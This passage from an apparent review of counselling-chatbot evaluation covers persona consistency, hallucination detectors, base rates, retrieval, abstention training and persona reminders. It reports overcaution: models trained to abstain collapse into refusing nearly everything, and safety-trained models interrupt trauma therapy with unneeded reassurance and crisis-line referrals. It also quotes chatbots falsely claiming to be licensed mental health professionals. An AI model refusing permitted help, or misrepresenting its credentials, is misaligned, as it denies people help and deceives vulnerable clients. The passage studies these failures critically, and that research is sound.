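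A rule determines when a client becomes readier to change. A client who does not yet see a problem starts to consider change only after the counsellor has addressed what motivates that client, and starts preparing for change only when no beliefs stand in the way. For example, if a drinker who sees no problem cares most about his daughter and the counsellor talks only about his liver, he should not start to consider change. A client's change of mind is correct if it meets these conditions.

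MASC also uses these targets to generate replies. Three models draft and revise the client's next line, other models check whether it shows the intended emotion, readiness and response, and the system tries again if it does not. Peng and colleagues report that the resulting clients are more consistent than those produced by existing methods. The comparison somewhat favours MASC, because MASC aims for the same qualities the benchmark measures. The rule also allows a client to advance or stay put but never to slip back, although people who are trying to stop drinking often do.

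### When a counsellor should adapt

Consistency can be a poor goal for a counsellor persona. Kumar and colleagues point out that psychotherapy research expects therapists to adapt to the client and the moment. They used 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit to test whether models adapt in this way. They use "advisory persona" to mean the approach taken in a single reply, not a lasting identity.

They distinguish five approaches. A "Healer" comforts and a "Stoic" challenges, but both help the person face reality and make their own decision. A "Technician" gives neutral, practical help. An "Enabler" comforts without respecting reality or the person's own judgement, and a "Doomer" challenges harshly and offers no way forward.

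A language model classified highly rated human replies and those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Healers made up 46.2% of the human replies and between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies, depending on the model. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse". They summarise it with the effective number of approaches,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of replies that take approach i. If a model used all five equally, N would be 5. If it used one for 95% of replies and another for the rest, N would be about 1.2. The human replies had a value of 3.87, and the three models had values from 1.01 to 1.45. Using a different judge changed the size of the difference but not its direction.

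A chatbot that comforts the user in the same way every time would do very well on a consistency test, even when comfort is not what the user needs. If a user named Dana writes that she is dreading the anniversary of her brother's death, comfort is a reasonable response. If she writes that she has decided never to see her parents again, she may need someone to ask what she would lose, and the same comfort would be worse advice even though it fits the persona.

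More variety alone does not solve the problem. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo to imitate the human replies, its effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to more than 4. But where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were harsh and unhelpful. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice preferred the original model's replies about three times out of four, even when considering what would help in the longer term.

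A better method used human replies only to select the approach, let the model write the words, and then trained the model further on quality ratings. In a second study, 159 raters rated this model above the original in 56.3% of comparisons on longer-term help and 49.5% on what the person would want now. The raters also thought it somewhat more likely to do harm, although the LLM judges had predicted less harm.

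The original model's internal activity apparently contained more information about the situation than its replies reflected. A simple classifier using that activity, recorded before the model wrote anything, identified 75% of the cases that called for a constructive challenge, but only 5% of the model's replies to those cases offered one. This does not prove that the model understood what was needed, because much of the signal may come from the topic. Across all three types of case, a classifier that used only the model's initial representation of the words reached 59.9% accuracy, not far below the 65.4% reached with the internal activity.

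These results suggest also applying Peng and colleagues' division to counsellors, although they concern single replies to strangers, and highly rated advice on Reddit is not always good. A chatbot's honesty about being an AI and its refusal to set doses should be the same in every session, while the balance between comfort and challenge should depend on what Dana has just written. Scoring that balance would require whole conversations because, as Kumar and colleagues note, a blunt reply can look worse on its own than in a relationship where the person already trusts the adviser.

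## Detecting hallucinations in counselling responses

Although a counsellor's manner can reasonably change between replies, a made-up drug is always an error. Ni and colleagues found such errors by having people read all 2,075 answers in their study. A counselling service sends far more replies than its staff can read, so it would need a program to flag suspicious ones. Researchers developed most of these programs for factual questions. The programs' assumptions hold well enough for a phone number or a date, but often fail for supportive talk, where many different replies are acceptable and there is no reference text to check them against.

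### Comparing repeated samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check a reply by having the model answer the same message again many times. If the model has learned a fact well, the fact should recur in most of the new answers, whereas an invented detail should vary. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sentence of the original reply alongside one of the new answers and decides whether the answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the score for sentence i is the average over N answers:

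S(i) = (1/N) × Σ xᵢₙ

Suppose Dana asks for the grief clinic's phone number. The sentence giving the number in the original reply scores 0.95 if 19 of 20 new answers give a different number, and 0 if all 20 repeat the original number.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, most of them about people. Its passage-level scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of accuracy. The correlation was 0.86 when the passages were compared with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of with repeated samples, so repeated sampling worked nearly as well as a reference text.

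Semantic entropy applies the same idea to the meaning of whole answers. As Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, explain, the method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. H is 0 if all ten answers give the same phone number, 0.50 if eight give one number and two give another, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

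Both methods use disagreement between samples as a sign that the model has made something up. But when Dana cannot decide whether to spend the anniversary with her parents, several quite different replies are acceptable. Samples that differed in this way would be treated as suspect even if none contained a falsehood. Li and Du note that ambiguity also makes it hard to sort answers into separate groups. They let an answer belong partly to several groups, but they tested this on short factual answers.

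Repeated sampling also misses falsehoods that the model produces every time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* covers only arbitrary errors, meaning those that change with irrelevant details such as a random seed. It excludes answers that are consistently wrong because the model learned a common misconception. In counselling, every sample could contain the overclaim "talking about it always helps", or a claim to be a psychiatrist if the system prompt assigns that role.

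### Rephrasing the question and asking a second model

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for catching some errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. In its example, a model answers that 3691 is not a prime number because it is divisible by 7 and 13, and when asked again, it still answers that 3691 is not prime. But when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly answers yes, which contradicts its first answer.

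SAC3 has a language model write several rephrasings of a question and discards any that change its meaning. It then asks a second model the original question and asks both models the rephrasings. It uses another prompt to compare each new question-answer pair with the original pair, scoring 1 if they differ in meaning. The final score adds the average disagreement for the first model on the rephrasings, the second model on the original question, and the second model on the rephrasings.

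Zhang and colleagues report SAC3's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing would give 50%. SAC3 reached 99.4% and 97.0% on two sets of yes-or-no questions, and 88.0% and 77.2% on two sets of open factual questions.

The method assumes that a rephrased question has the same right answer. Suppose Dana writes, "I don't know if I can face my parents." Rephrasing this as "Should I see my parents?" turns an expression of dread into a request for advice, and a good counsellor would answer the two differently. Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two models with similar post-training could give the same unfounded reassurance.

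### Checking claims against a reference

RefChecker, which Hu and colleagues published in 2024, breaks a reply into small claims and compares each with a reference text. Other systems first search for relevant documents to check the reply against. If they find a suitable one, they can catch a falsehood that a model repeats every time, such as calling sertraline a benzodiazepine. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns that incomplete, outdated or irrelevant documents can make a detector miss false statements or flag true ones.

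Much of what a counsellor says can't be checked against an outside document. If the chatbot tells Dana that she seems to feel guilty for outliving her brother, no drug reference or clinical guideline can confirm it. A checker can instead compare the response with the conversation, which would reveal an error such as referring to her sister's death rather than her brother's. But interpretations are meant to go beyond the client's words, so a strict checker would flag many good ones. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), another survey, notes that checks against the dialogue may work less well in loosely structured conversations.

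### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge reads the user's message and the reply, and decides whether the reply contains a hallucination based on what it learned in training. It needs neither repeated samples nor a reference text. The method assumes that the judge has the relevant knowledge and applies the same standard as a clinician.

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 mental health professionals. It used 100 questions from a public counselling forum, each answered separately by a human therapist, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five professionals rated each answer and copied out any sentences they thought were wrong. The study then gave nine language models the same task and counted how many sentences each model found out of those that at least two professionals had flagged.

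Five of the nine judges found none of the flagged factual errors in the AI-written answers. Three others found 9.1% of those in Gemini's answers and none in the other models' answers. GPT-5 did best, finding 12.5% in GPT-4's answers, 25% in Llama's and 45.5% in Gemini's. These percentages appear to rest on very few sentences (9.1% could be one in eleven), but the judges also gave most AI-written answers near-perfect factual scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 61.3% of the flagged errors in the human therapists' answers and none in the models' answers, so at least one judge could recognise errors but missed them in AI-written text.

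*When Can We Trust* (Badawi, 2026) also found that LLM judges gave higher scores than human experts did. The judges were reliable on how much guidance and information a reply contained, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance.

### A detector trained on counselling replies

Hussain and colleagues compared all these approaches on counselling data and built their own detector. They collected 4,418 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, of which 87 replies (1.97%) contained a hallucination. Their annotators were clinicians, healthcare administrators, patients and carers. Three annotators from different groups had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. A separate set of 3,368 pairs contained 124 omissions (3.68%).

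Their detector works in two stages. A language model first rates a reply on up to 15 features in five groups, mostly on scales from 1 to 10:

| Group | What the language model looks for |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Contradictions among the reply's factual statements |
| Entities and relationships | Names, and links between them, that seem invented |
| Factual accuracy | Claims that conflict with medical or psychological knowledge |
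| Linguistic uncertainty | Hedging, expressions of certainty and vague wording |
| Tone and professionalism | Relevance, emotional tone and suitability for therapy |

A conventional classifier then learns from labelled examples how to combine these ratings, usually together with an LLM judge's overall scores for hallucination and omission. The researchers tried eight classifiers, including logistic regression, a small neural network and several methods that combine many decision trees.

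They argue that a language model can do the first stage even though it is a poor judge, because rating how much a reply hedges is simpler than deciding whether it contains a hallucination. This is convincing for hedging, which is visible in the text, but less so for invented names and false claims, because recognising those takes knowledge the judge lacked. Used alone, the rating for invented names had an AUC of 0.519, barely better than guessing.

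Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, recall is the share of hallucinations it catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, raised no false alarms but caught only 9.3% of hallucinations, for an F1 of 0.17. The feature-based classifier had a precision of 0.767, a recall of 0.673 and an F1 of 0.717.

The judge and the classifier scored two replies very differently. When a user described struggling with anxiety, the chatbot replied, "As a mental health professional, I've worked with many individuals" with similar feelings. The judge gave this a hallucination score of 2 out of 10, but the classifier gave it a hallucination probability of 1.0. Another reply began "As a licensed mental health professional". The judge again gave it a 2 and rated it mostly accurate, while the classifier gave it a probability of 0.79. The best cut-off for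 the judge was also 2, so whether it missed these replies depends on whether a score of exactly 2 was flagged.

The classifier did not catch such claims reliably. In a third reply, the chatbot advised someone in existential distress to contact a friend, relative or "mental health professional (like me)", and the classifier gave the reply a hallucination probability of 0.0005. Hussain and colleagues explain that the emotional subject led to more hedging, which misled the classifier. They attribute its success with the licensed professional reply to a combination of hedging and certainty. The classifier therefore seems to have responded more to the style of these replies than to the false claim they share.

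Other results also suggest that the clinical features matter less than training on labelled examples. A classifier that used only surface statistics, such as length, punctuation and hedging words, reached an F1 of 0.661. Another used a single probability from Llama 3.3 plus the length of the reply and reached 0.727, slightly higher than the classifier with the full set of features.

### Balanced and unbalanced test samples

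Hussain and colleagues say that their detector achieved its score under the realistic imbalance of the data, in which about 2% of replies contain hallucinations. Their results table indicates otherwise. A detector's mistakes are the hallucinations it misses plus its false alarms, so its accuracy A, precision P and recall R together determine what share of the test replies contained hallucinations:

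share = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For GPT-4o-mini, this gives 0.454/0.907, or 50%. The same calculation for the other methods gives different shares:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.523 | 0.576 | 0.172 | 0.27 | 50% |
| RefChecker | 0.451 | 0.227 | 0.354 | 0.28 | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.093 | 0.17 | 50% |
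| GPT-5 as judge | 0.936 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.15 | 3.7% |
| o3 as judge | 0.943 | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.09 | 3.7% |
| Surface text statistics | 0.672 | 0.691 | 0.644 | 0.66 | 51% |
| Feature-based classifier | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.72 | 47% |

The shares near 50% fit the balanced sampling that the researchers describe. Another of their experiments used a balanced set of 174 replies, exactly twice the number of hallucinations. SAC3 had an accuracy of 0.900 but detected no hallucinations. According to the paper, it flagged no replies, in which case 10% of its test replies must have contained hallucinations.

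F1 scores from samples with different shares of hallucinations are not comparable, because precision falls when hallucinations are rarer. GPT-5 scored 0.15 on a sample with few hallucinations, while the classifier scored 0.72 on one where about half the replies had them. The second data set, of 994 mental health conversations, has the same problem. The figures imply that GPT-4o-mini was tested at the natural hallucination share of 24%, while the classifier, which scored 0.849, was tested at 50%.

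F1 can also be fairly high on a balanced sample even if a detector cannot tell replies apart. A program that flagged every reply would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The surface statistics scored slightly less than this, and the feature-based classifier only slightly more. The classifier was still informative, since its accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for flagging everything. But the best omission detector had an F1 of only 0.637, lower than flagging everything.

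The scores are uncertain too, because dividing 87 hallucinations among five rounds of testing leaves only about 17 per round. Hussain and colleagues state that the standard deviation of F1 between rounds was below 0.02, but their detailed results for hallucinations show standard deviations of up to 0.226, and 0.132 for the best combination of language model and classifier in that comparison.

### What an alarm would mean in a working service

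A counselling service needs to know what share of a detector's alarms would be correct on the service's own replies. This share depends on the base rate, which is how common hallucinations are in those replies.

In a balanced sample of 2,000 replies, 1,000 would contain a hallucination, and the classifier would flag 673 of them. Since 76.7% of the replies it flags do contain a hallucination, it would also flag about 204 of the 1,000 replies without one, a false positive rate of about 20%.

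Suppose a service sends 10,000 replies, of which 1.97% contain a hallucination. The classifier would catch 133 of the 197 hallucinations, but it would also flag about 2,000 (20%) of the 9,803 replies without one. Only about 6% of the roughly 2,140 flagged replies would contain a hallucination, and F1 would fall from 0.72 to 0.11. At Ni and colleagues' hallucination rate of 6.5%, about 19% of flagged replies would contain one.

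The same calculation puts the other methods on an equal footing, assuming that their recall and false alarm rates stay the same when hallucinations are rarer:

| Method | Hallucinations caught, of 197 | False alarms, of 9,803 | Alarms that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 34 | 1,240 | 3% | 0.05 |
| RefChecker | 70 | 4,980 | 1% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 30 | 340 | 8% | 0.11 |
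| o3 as judge | 15 | 240 | 6% | 0.07 |
| Surface text statistics | 127 | 2,820 | 4% | 0.08 |
| Feature-based classifier | 133 | 2,000 | 6% | 0.11 |

At this base rate, the classifier and GPT-5 have the same F1, but the classifier catches over four times as many hallucinations and raises about six times as many false alarms. RefChecker flagged 51% of sound replies and 35% of hallucinated ones, so a reply it flagged would be less likely to contain a hallucination than one picked at random.

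GPT-4o-mini is missing from the table because its false alarm rate is unknown. It raised no false alarms on a balanced sample, but the sample had only about 87 sound replies, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a service would get around 300 false alarms for every 18 hallucinations caught.

The classifier's alarms would be right only 6% of the time, which is too rarely to justify blocking replies automatically, since the service would block about 15 sound replies for every hallucination. The alarms could still help a human reviewer decide what to read, because the classifier would flag about a fifth of all replies and catch two thirds of the hallucinations. A developer could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before flagging a reply, but the classifier would then miss more hallucinations. For half the alarms to be right without losing any recall,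 the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.4%.

The original test of SelfCheckGPT calls for similar caution because 73% of its sentences were at least partly false. SelfCheckGPT scored 93 out of 100 for finding them on the test's main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would have scored 73 on that test, but only about 2 on Hussain and colleagues' replies.

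### How well people detect hallucinations

Hussain and colleagues compared their detector with 55 human annotators, whose average F1 was 0.536. The researchers had recruited 233 people but excluded everyone who scored below 0.2.

| Group | People | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 15 | 0.667 |
| Patients | 17 | 0.623 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.556 |
| Licensed mental health providers | 9 | 0.426 |
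| Mental health researchers | 9 | 0.406 |

The remaining annotator was an administrator. The overall figure is the average of the five group scores, and weighting the groups by size would raise it to about 0.56.

This is a weak benchmark. Removing low scorers raises the average automatically, and the people who remained are not typical of the 233. Some of those removed scored zero because they saw no hallucinations, so they may have been careful. If 1.97% of all replies contained a hallucination, an annotator who read 20 replies would have a 67% chance of seeing none. Some annotators saw none, which also suggests that annotators worked with far fewer hallucinations than the classifier did, so the classifier's score of 0.717 does not show that it outperforms people.

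Hussain and colleagues suggest that patients and carers did better than professionals because they have direct experience of mental health problems. But that explanation does not apply to the general public, who scored highest. The labelling rule may have contributed, because if a clinician noticed a subtle error that the other annotators and the senior expert did not accept, the clinician's answer would count as a false alarm. With nine people in each professional group, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

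### Disagreement among experts

A detector can only be as good as the labels used to train and test it, and experts can disagree about those labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute training session, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, which meant agreement with clinical evidence.

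Jafari and colleagues measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. It was 0.204 for correctness, and values below 0.40 count as poor. On this measure, about 80% of the variation in those scores came from the raters or from error.

Agreement was lowest, at 0.087, on whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because they lacked an explicit reminder that they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a reply to avoid claiming to be therapy and to suggest professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies, and that an average of the scores may not represent anyone's judgement.

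The experts in Li and colleagues' *CounselBench* agreed much more closely: Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for factual consistency, compared with 0.067 for correctness among the three psychiatrists. The study design probably explains part of the difference. The *CounselBench* experts saw four answers to each question side by side, including informal human answers that they rated clearly lower. When replies are similar in quality, as modern chatbots' may be, even small differences between raters produce a low correlation. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their shared average by only about half a point.

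The two studies suggest that agreement among experts depends on how the question is put, and that "Is this reply correct?" leaves much to personal judgement. They do not show that experts cannot recognise an invented drug. Hussain and colleagues required unanimity, which favours errors that nearly everyone recognises, so their 1.97% figure may leave out replies that some clinicians would call false. A detector trained on these labels would learn not to flag such replies.

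### Detectors that ask narrower questions

LLM judges seem to do better when the question is specific and the evidence is in the text. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges answered yes-or-no questions based on criteria informed by clinicians, such as whether the reply expands on the user's delusion or challenges it at any point. The instructions also settled borderline cases. For example, suggesting that the user has symptoms of a mental health condition does not count as challenging the delusion.

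The best judge, a Gemini model, agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.75. Two other models reached 0.68 and 0.56, and a majority vote was no better than the best single judge. These results concern the handling of delusions, so they are consistent with the poor results for hallucinations. A judge can see from the two messages whether a reply expands on a delusion, but not whether a statistic about grief is real. By contrast, Hussain and colleagues' judge had to rate hallucination on a 10-point scale, using a six-part definition that ranged from false citations to logical errors.

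*TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support chatbots that can use tools such as search, checks for invented content only in advice or facts that depend on the user's actual situation. After each of the chatbot's turns, a language model reads the whole conversation but checks only the latest reply. If it finds such advice or facts, it divides them into small units and checks whether each comes from something the user wrote or from a tool's results. It accepts reasonable generalisations, and does not check pure emotional support or general coping suggestions.

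This avoids many of the false alarms that supportive talk causes in other detectors. If the chatbot tells Dana that her dread makes sense, the checker has nothing to verify. If the chatbot recommends a grief clinic that no search returned, or mentions a sister she never brought up, the unit has no source and counts as a hallucination. But because general suggestions are exempt, false advice about how to stop a panic attack could pass as a coping suggestion.

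*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) notes that no hallucination benchmark specifically targets therapeutic dialogue, and that general-purpose detectors fail on clinical hallucinations. It proposes inserting known errors, such as invented diagnostic criteria or wrong steps in a trauma treatment, into AI-generated therapy sessions and checking whether detectors find them, with clinical manuals as the standard for what counts as an error. The inserted errors might differ from those chatbots make on their own, an objection that Manakul and colleagues raised about an earlier data set made by altering true texts.

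## Reducing the failures and what remains in deployed services

Detectors raise too many false alarms for a counselling service to rely on them alone, so developers also try to prevent failures before a reply reaches the client. They can give the model better information, train it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information, correct its output during generation, or restate its persona. Each method has worked in some tests, but most reduce only one kind of failure, and some make another kind more likely.

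### Retrieval from vetted sources

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a chatbot look up information it never learned, such as a clinic's phone number. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's message and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from them instead of from memory.

*Mitigating Hallucinations Using Ensemble of Knowledge Graph and Vector Store* (Muqtadir, Yousaf and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for mental health. One part turned documents and questions into vectors and picked the documents closest in meaning to the question. Another searched a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as disorders, treatments and genes. The system ranked and cross-checked both sets of results before the language model wrote its answer. The hallucination rate reportedly fell from 22% to 5%, and accuracy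 rose from 78% to 92%.

These figures are weak evidence about counselling, because the test questions that Muqtadir and colleagues list concern high blood pressure, diabetes drugs and the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. Retrieval suits such questions because a medical reference can answer them.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and separates three decisions in retrieval: what to search for, which source to trust, and which of the retrieved passages to use. A mistake in any of them can produce the same wrong answer. If Dana, the bereaved client in earlier examples, asks for the grief clinic's number, the search may miss the clinic's page or return an old one. Even if the search finds the right page, the model may overlook the number in a long prompt.

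Telling the model where each passage came from does not reliably improve its accuracy. In an experiment that Huang reviews, labels that separated retrieved passages from the model's own statements raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. Agreement between passages is weak evidence that they are correct, since several may copy the same article.

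Retrieval is therefore a good way to reduce errors about phone numbers, doses and drug interactions, provided that someone keeps the documents up to date. It does not help when Dana has lost a brother and the chatbot refers to her sister, because the correct fact was already in the prompt. It also does not determine what the model should do when a search finds nothing useful.

### Training that rewards abstention

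Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied that last problem in search agents, models that run several searches before answering. They kept the usual scoring of 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but added a reward for abstaining. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia, sometimes after showing it examples of good searches.

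| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples, no reward for abstaining | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Without examples, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Without examples, adaptive reward | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| With examples, no reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| With examples, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| With examples, adaptive reward | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

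A reward of only 0.05 made the model without examples refuse almost everything. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than carrying out a series of searches, so a model may learn to refuse before it learns to search well. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had equally unpredictable effects. When these made up 30% of the questions, the model without examples abstained 52.2% of the time and the model with examples 1.8%.

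The adaptive reward depends on how hard each question is for the model. Before this training, the researchers estimate the model's chance, p, of answering a question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is

r = 1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. They then raise or lower the reward if the model abstains less or more often than expected. The best setting was γ = 0.2. If p is 0.3, r is about 0.21, so an attempt is worth more on average than abstaining. If p is 0.1, r is about 0.37, and abstaining is worth more. Ignoring the later adjustment, the break-even point is a 25% chance of being right. That may be acceptable for trivia, but a counselling service would want far more certainty before its chatbot answered a question about a dose.

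The alternative, which Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, is to subtract points for wrong answers. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that training models this way can also end in blanket refusal under certain conditions. Suppose a model answers a question with probability s. The reward changes s by an amount proportional to s(1 − s). Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull s back up if it falls too low, but that pull is also proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty is strong enough to make it start again.

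The slide into refusal begins if answering every question would lose points on average and a change in how readily the model answers one question partly carries over to others. Penalties on hard questions then make it less likely to answer easy ones. The developer may not notice, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering. This would help explain the two training runs that collapsed into refusal in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment.

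Che and colleagues also found that a common training method can encourage guessing. The method compares each reply's reward with those of other replies to the same question and rescales the differences. When the model rarely answers, the rescaling keeps only the penalty's sign, not its size, so a penalty of 4.5 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The developer intended the model to answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but the training favours answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

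Their remedy is to make the model always give an answer together with a confidence, c, and to score the confidence separately:

score = 1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time scores an average of 0.79 if it reports a confidence of 0.7, but only 0.70 if it reports complete certainty. The deployed software then withholds answers whose reported confidence is below a chosen threshold. A counselling service could set a high threshold for medication and a lower one for sleep advice, and change either without retraining the model.

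In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the model decline questions it could still solve, while training on confidence improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together. The proof does not cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to write. The method also needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and much of counselling has no such answers.

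### Corrections while the model writes

Some methods leave the model's training alone and change how it produces a particular reply. One compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied text. In the general form that Huang gives, each candidate word w receives the score

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the word's probability when the text is in the model's input, p₋ is its probability when the text is left out, and a and b are weights. Suppose a model gives "sister" a probability of 0.5 and "brother" 0.4 with Dana's messages in its input, and 0.5 and 0.1 without them. Ordinary generation favours "sister". With a = 2 and b = 1, "brother" scores higher because Dana's messages raised its probability but not that of "sister".

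The same calculation would favour a wrong dose from an outdated leaflet, because it measures how much the text influences a word, not whether the text is true. In counselling, the text includes what the client writes. For the man who believes a cartel is after him, relying more on the conversation could make the model more likely to treat his belief as fact.

Other methods act on the model's internal activity or on a finished draft. Huang's review shows that these methods differ greatly in the access to the model they need.

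| Correction | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions with and without the text | Word probabilities | Follows the text even when it is wrong |
| Compare predictions from earlier and later layers | Results from inside the model | Disagreement between layers does not identify a falsehood |
| Edit internal activity | Activations | Depends on the examples used to find the edit |
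| Search for evidence and revise the draft | Text only | A revision may change what the reply was meant to do |
| Have the model question its own draft | Text only | The checks rely on the same knowledge as the draft |
| Remove or soften uncertain claims | Text only | The remaining reply may say very little |

A company that accesses a commercial model over the internet can usually use only the text-based methods, which rules out activation capping. Of these methods, searching and revising is the most promising for factual advice because it adds evidence the model lacks. In supportive replies, though, removing every unsupported sentence could also remove the interpretation or encouragement that made the reply useful.

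### Reminding a model of its persona

Reinforcement learning can make a simulated client more consistent, but it requires access to the model's parameters. A reminder is much easier to add. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. In each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day.

Each conversation had 28 turns. After every four turns, four language models rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. The researchers tried two fixed messages, one with the entire persona description and the other with only an instruction to remember it. They sent each message either on a schedule or when the score had moved far enough from its first value. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its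 first ratings and wrote a specific correction, such as to show more restlessness. The student model received each message only for its next reply, and the friend never received it.

| Reminder | Number given | First score | Final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Full description, on schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, on schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
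| Full description, after drift | 4 (median) | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 5 (median) | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 3 (median) | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder worked no better overall than a fixed schedule and used no fewer reminders. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. The full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, and specific corrections worked far better than both.

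The 87% applies only to the period after the eighth turn, when reminders could begin to take effect. Students who received specific corrections still lost 7.7 points on average, about 6 of them before any reminder, judging by the fitted rate of decline. A developer might prevent more of the loss by starting reminders sooner, although Leins and colleagues did not test this. Part of the early decline may be natural, since a student may list several difficulties when asked about the day and then talk about one of them.

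The monitor and the later measure of success used the same questionnaire, which gave the specific corrections another advantage. The student may have learned to display the listed symptoms without becoming a more believable person. No human rated the conversations. Leins and colleagues measured stability against the model's own first behaviour, so a reminder could preserve a poor portrayal.

The tests covered only simulated students. A trainer could reasonably repeat a simulated client's full description every few turns, since this takes little compute and needs no monitor. For a counsellor character, the result depends on the description's content. Repeating "You are a doctor of psychiatry" to a character such as Emilie would help it keep making that false claim.

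### Saying less and leaving things out

Abstention training and the removal of uncertain claims both reduce hallucinations partly by making the model say less. This is usually sensible for a question about a rare drug interaction, but it is dangerous in a crisis, where "I don't know" is itself an omission. In Ni and colleagues' study, answers to crisis questions already contained omissions far more often than hallucinations, so a remedy that reduced hallucinations but added omissions would do harm where the risk is greatest.

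Services can avoid both inventing and omitting some kinds of information. For example, a service can store the correct crisis line for each country and have ordinary software insert it, though deciding when to insert it is harder.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that models now give such safety messages when treatment calls for something else. Its main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. With a therapist's guidance, the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. Four models replied to 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions, and three other language models judged the replies.

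In one session, a client reliving a car crash describes being frozen in front of oncoming traffic. A therapist following the treatment manual would ask for a distress rating and let the account continue. Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead told the client they were safe and led them through a breathing exercise, which interrupts the treatment. The words "you are safe" appeared in 34% to 42% of replies from three of the four models. The paper also reports 274 cases in which models inappropriately mentioned crisis lines or emergency services.

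Some of these safety messages were themselves hallucinations. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency. For example, it told a client who was recalling a hostage situation to follow instructions from the authorities at the scene, although earlier turns had established that the event was in the past.

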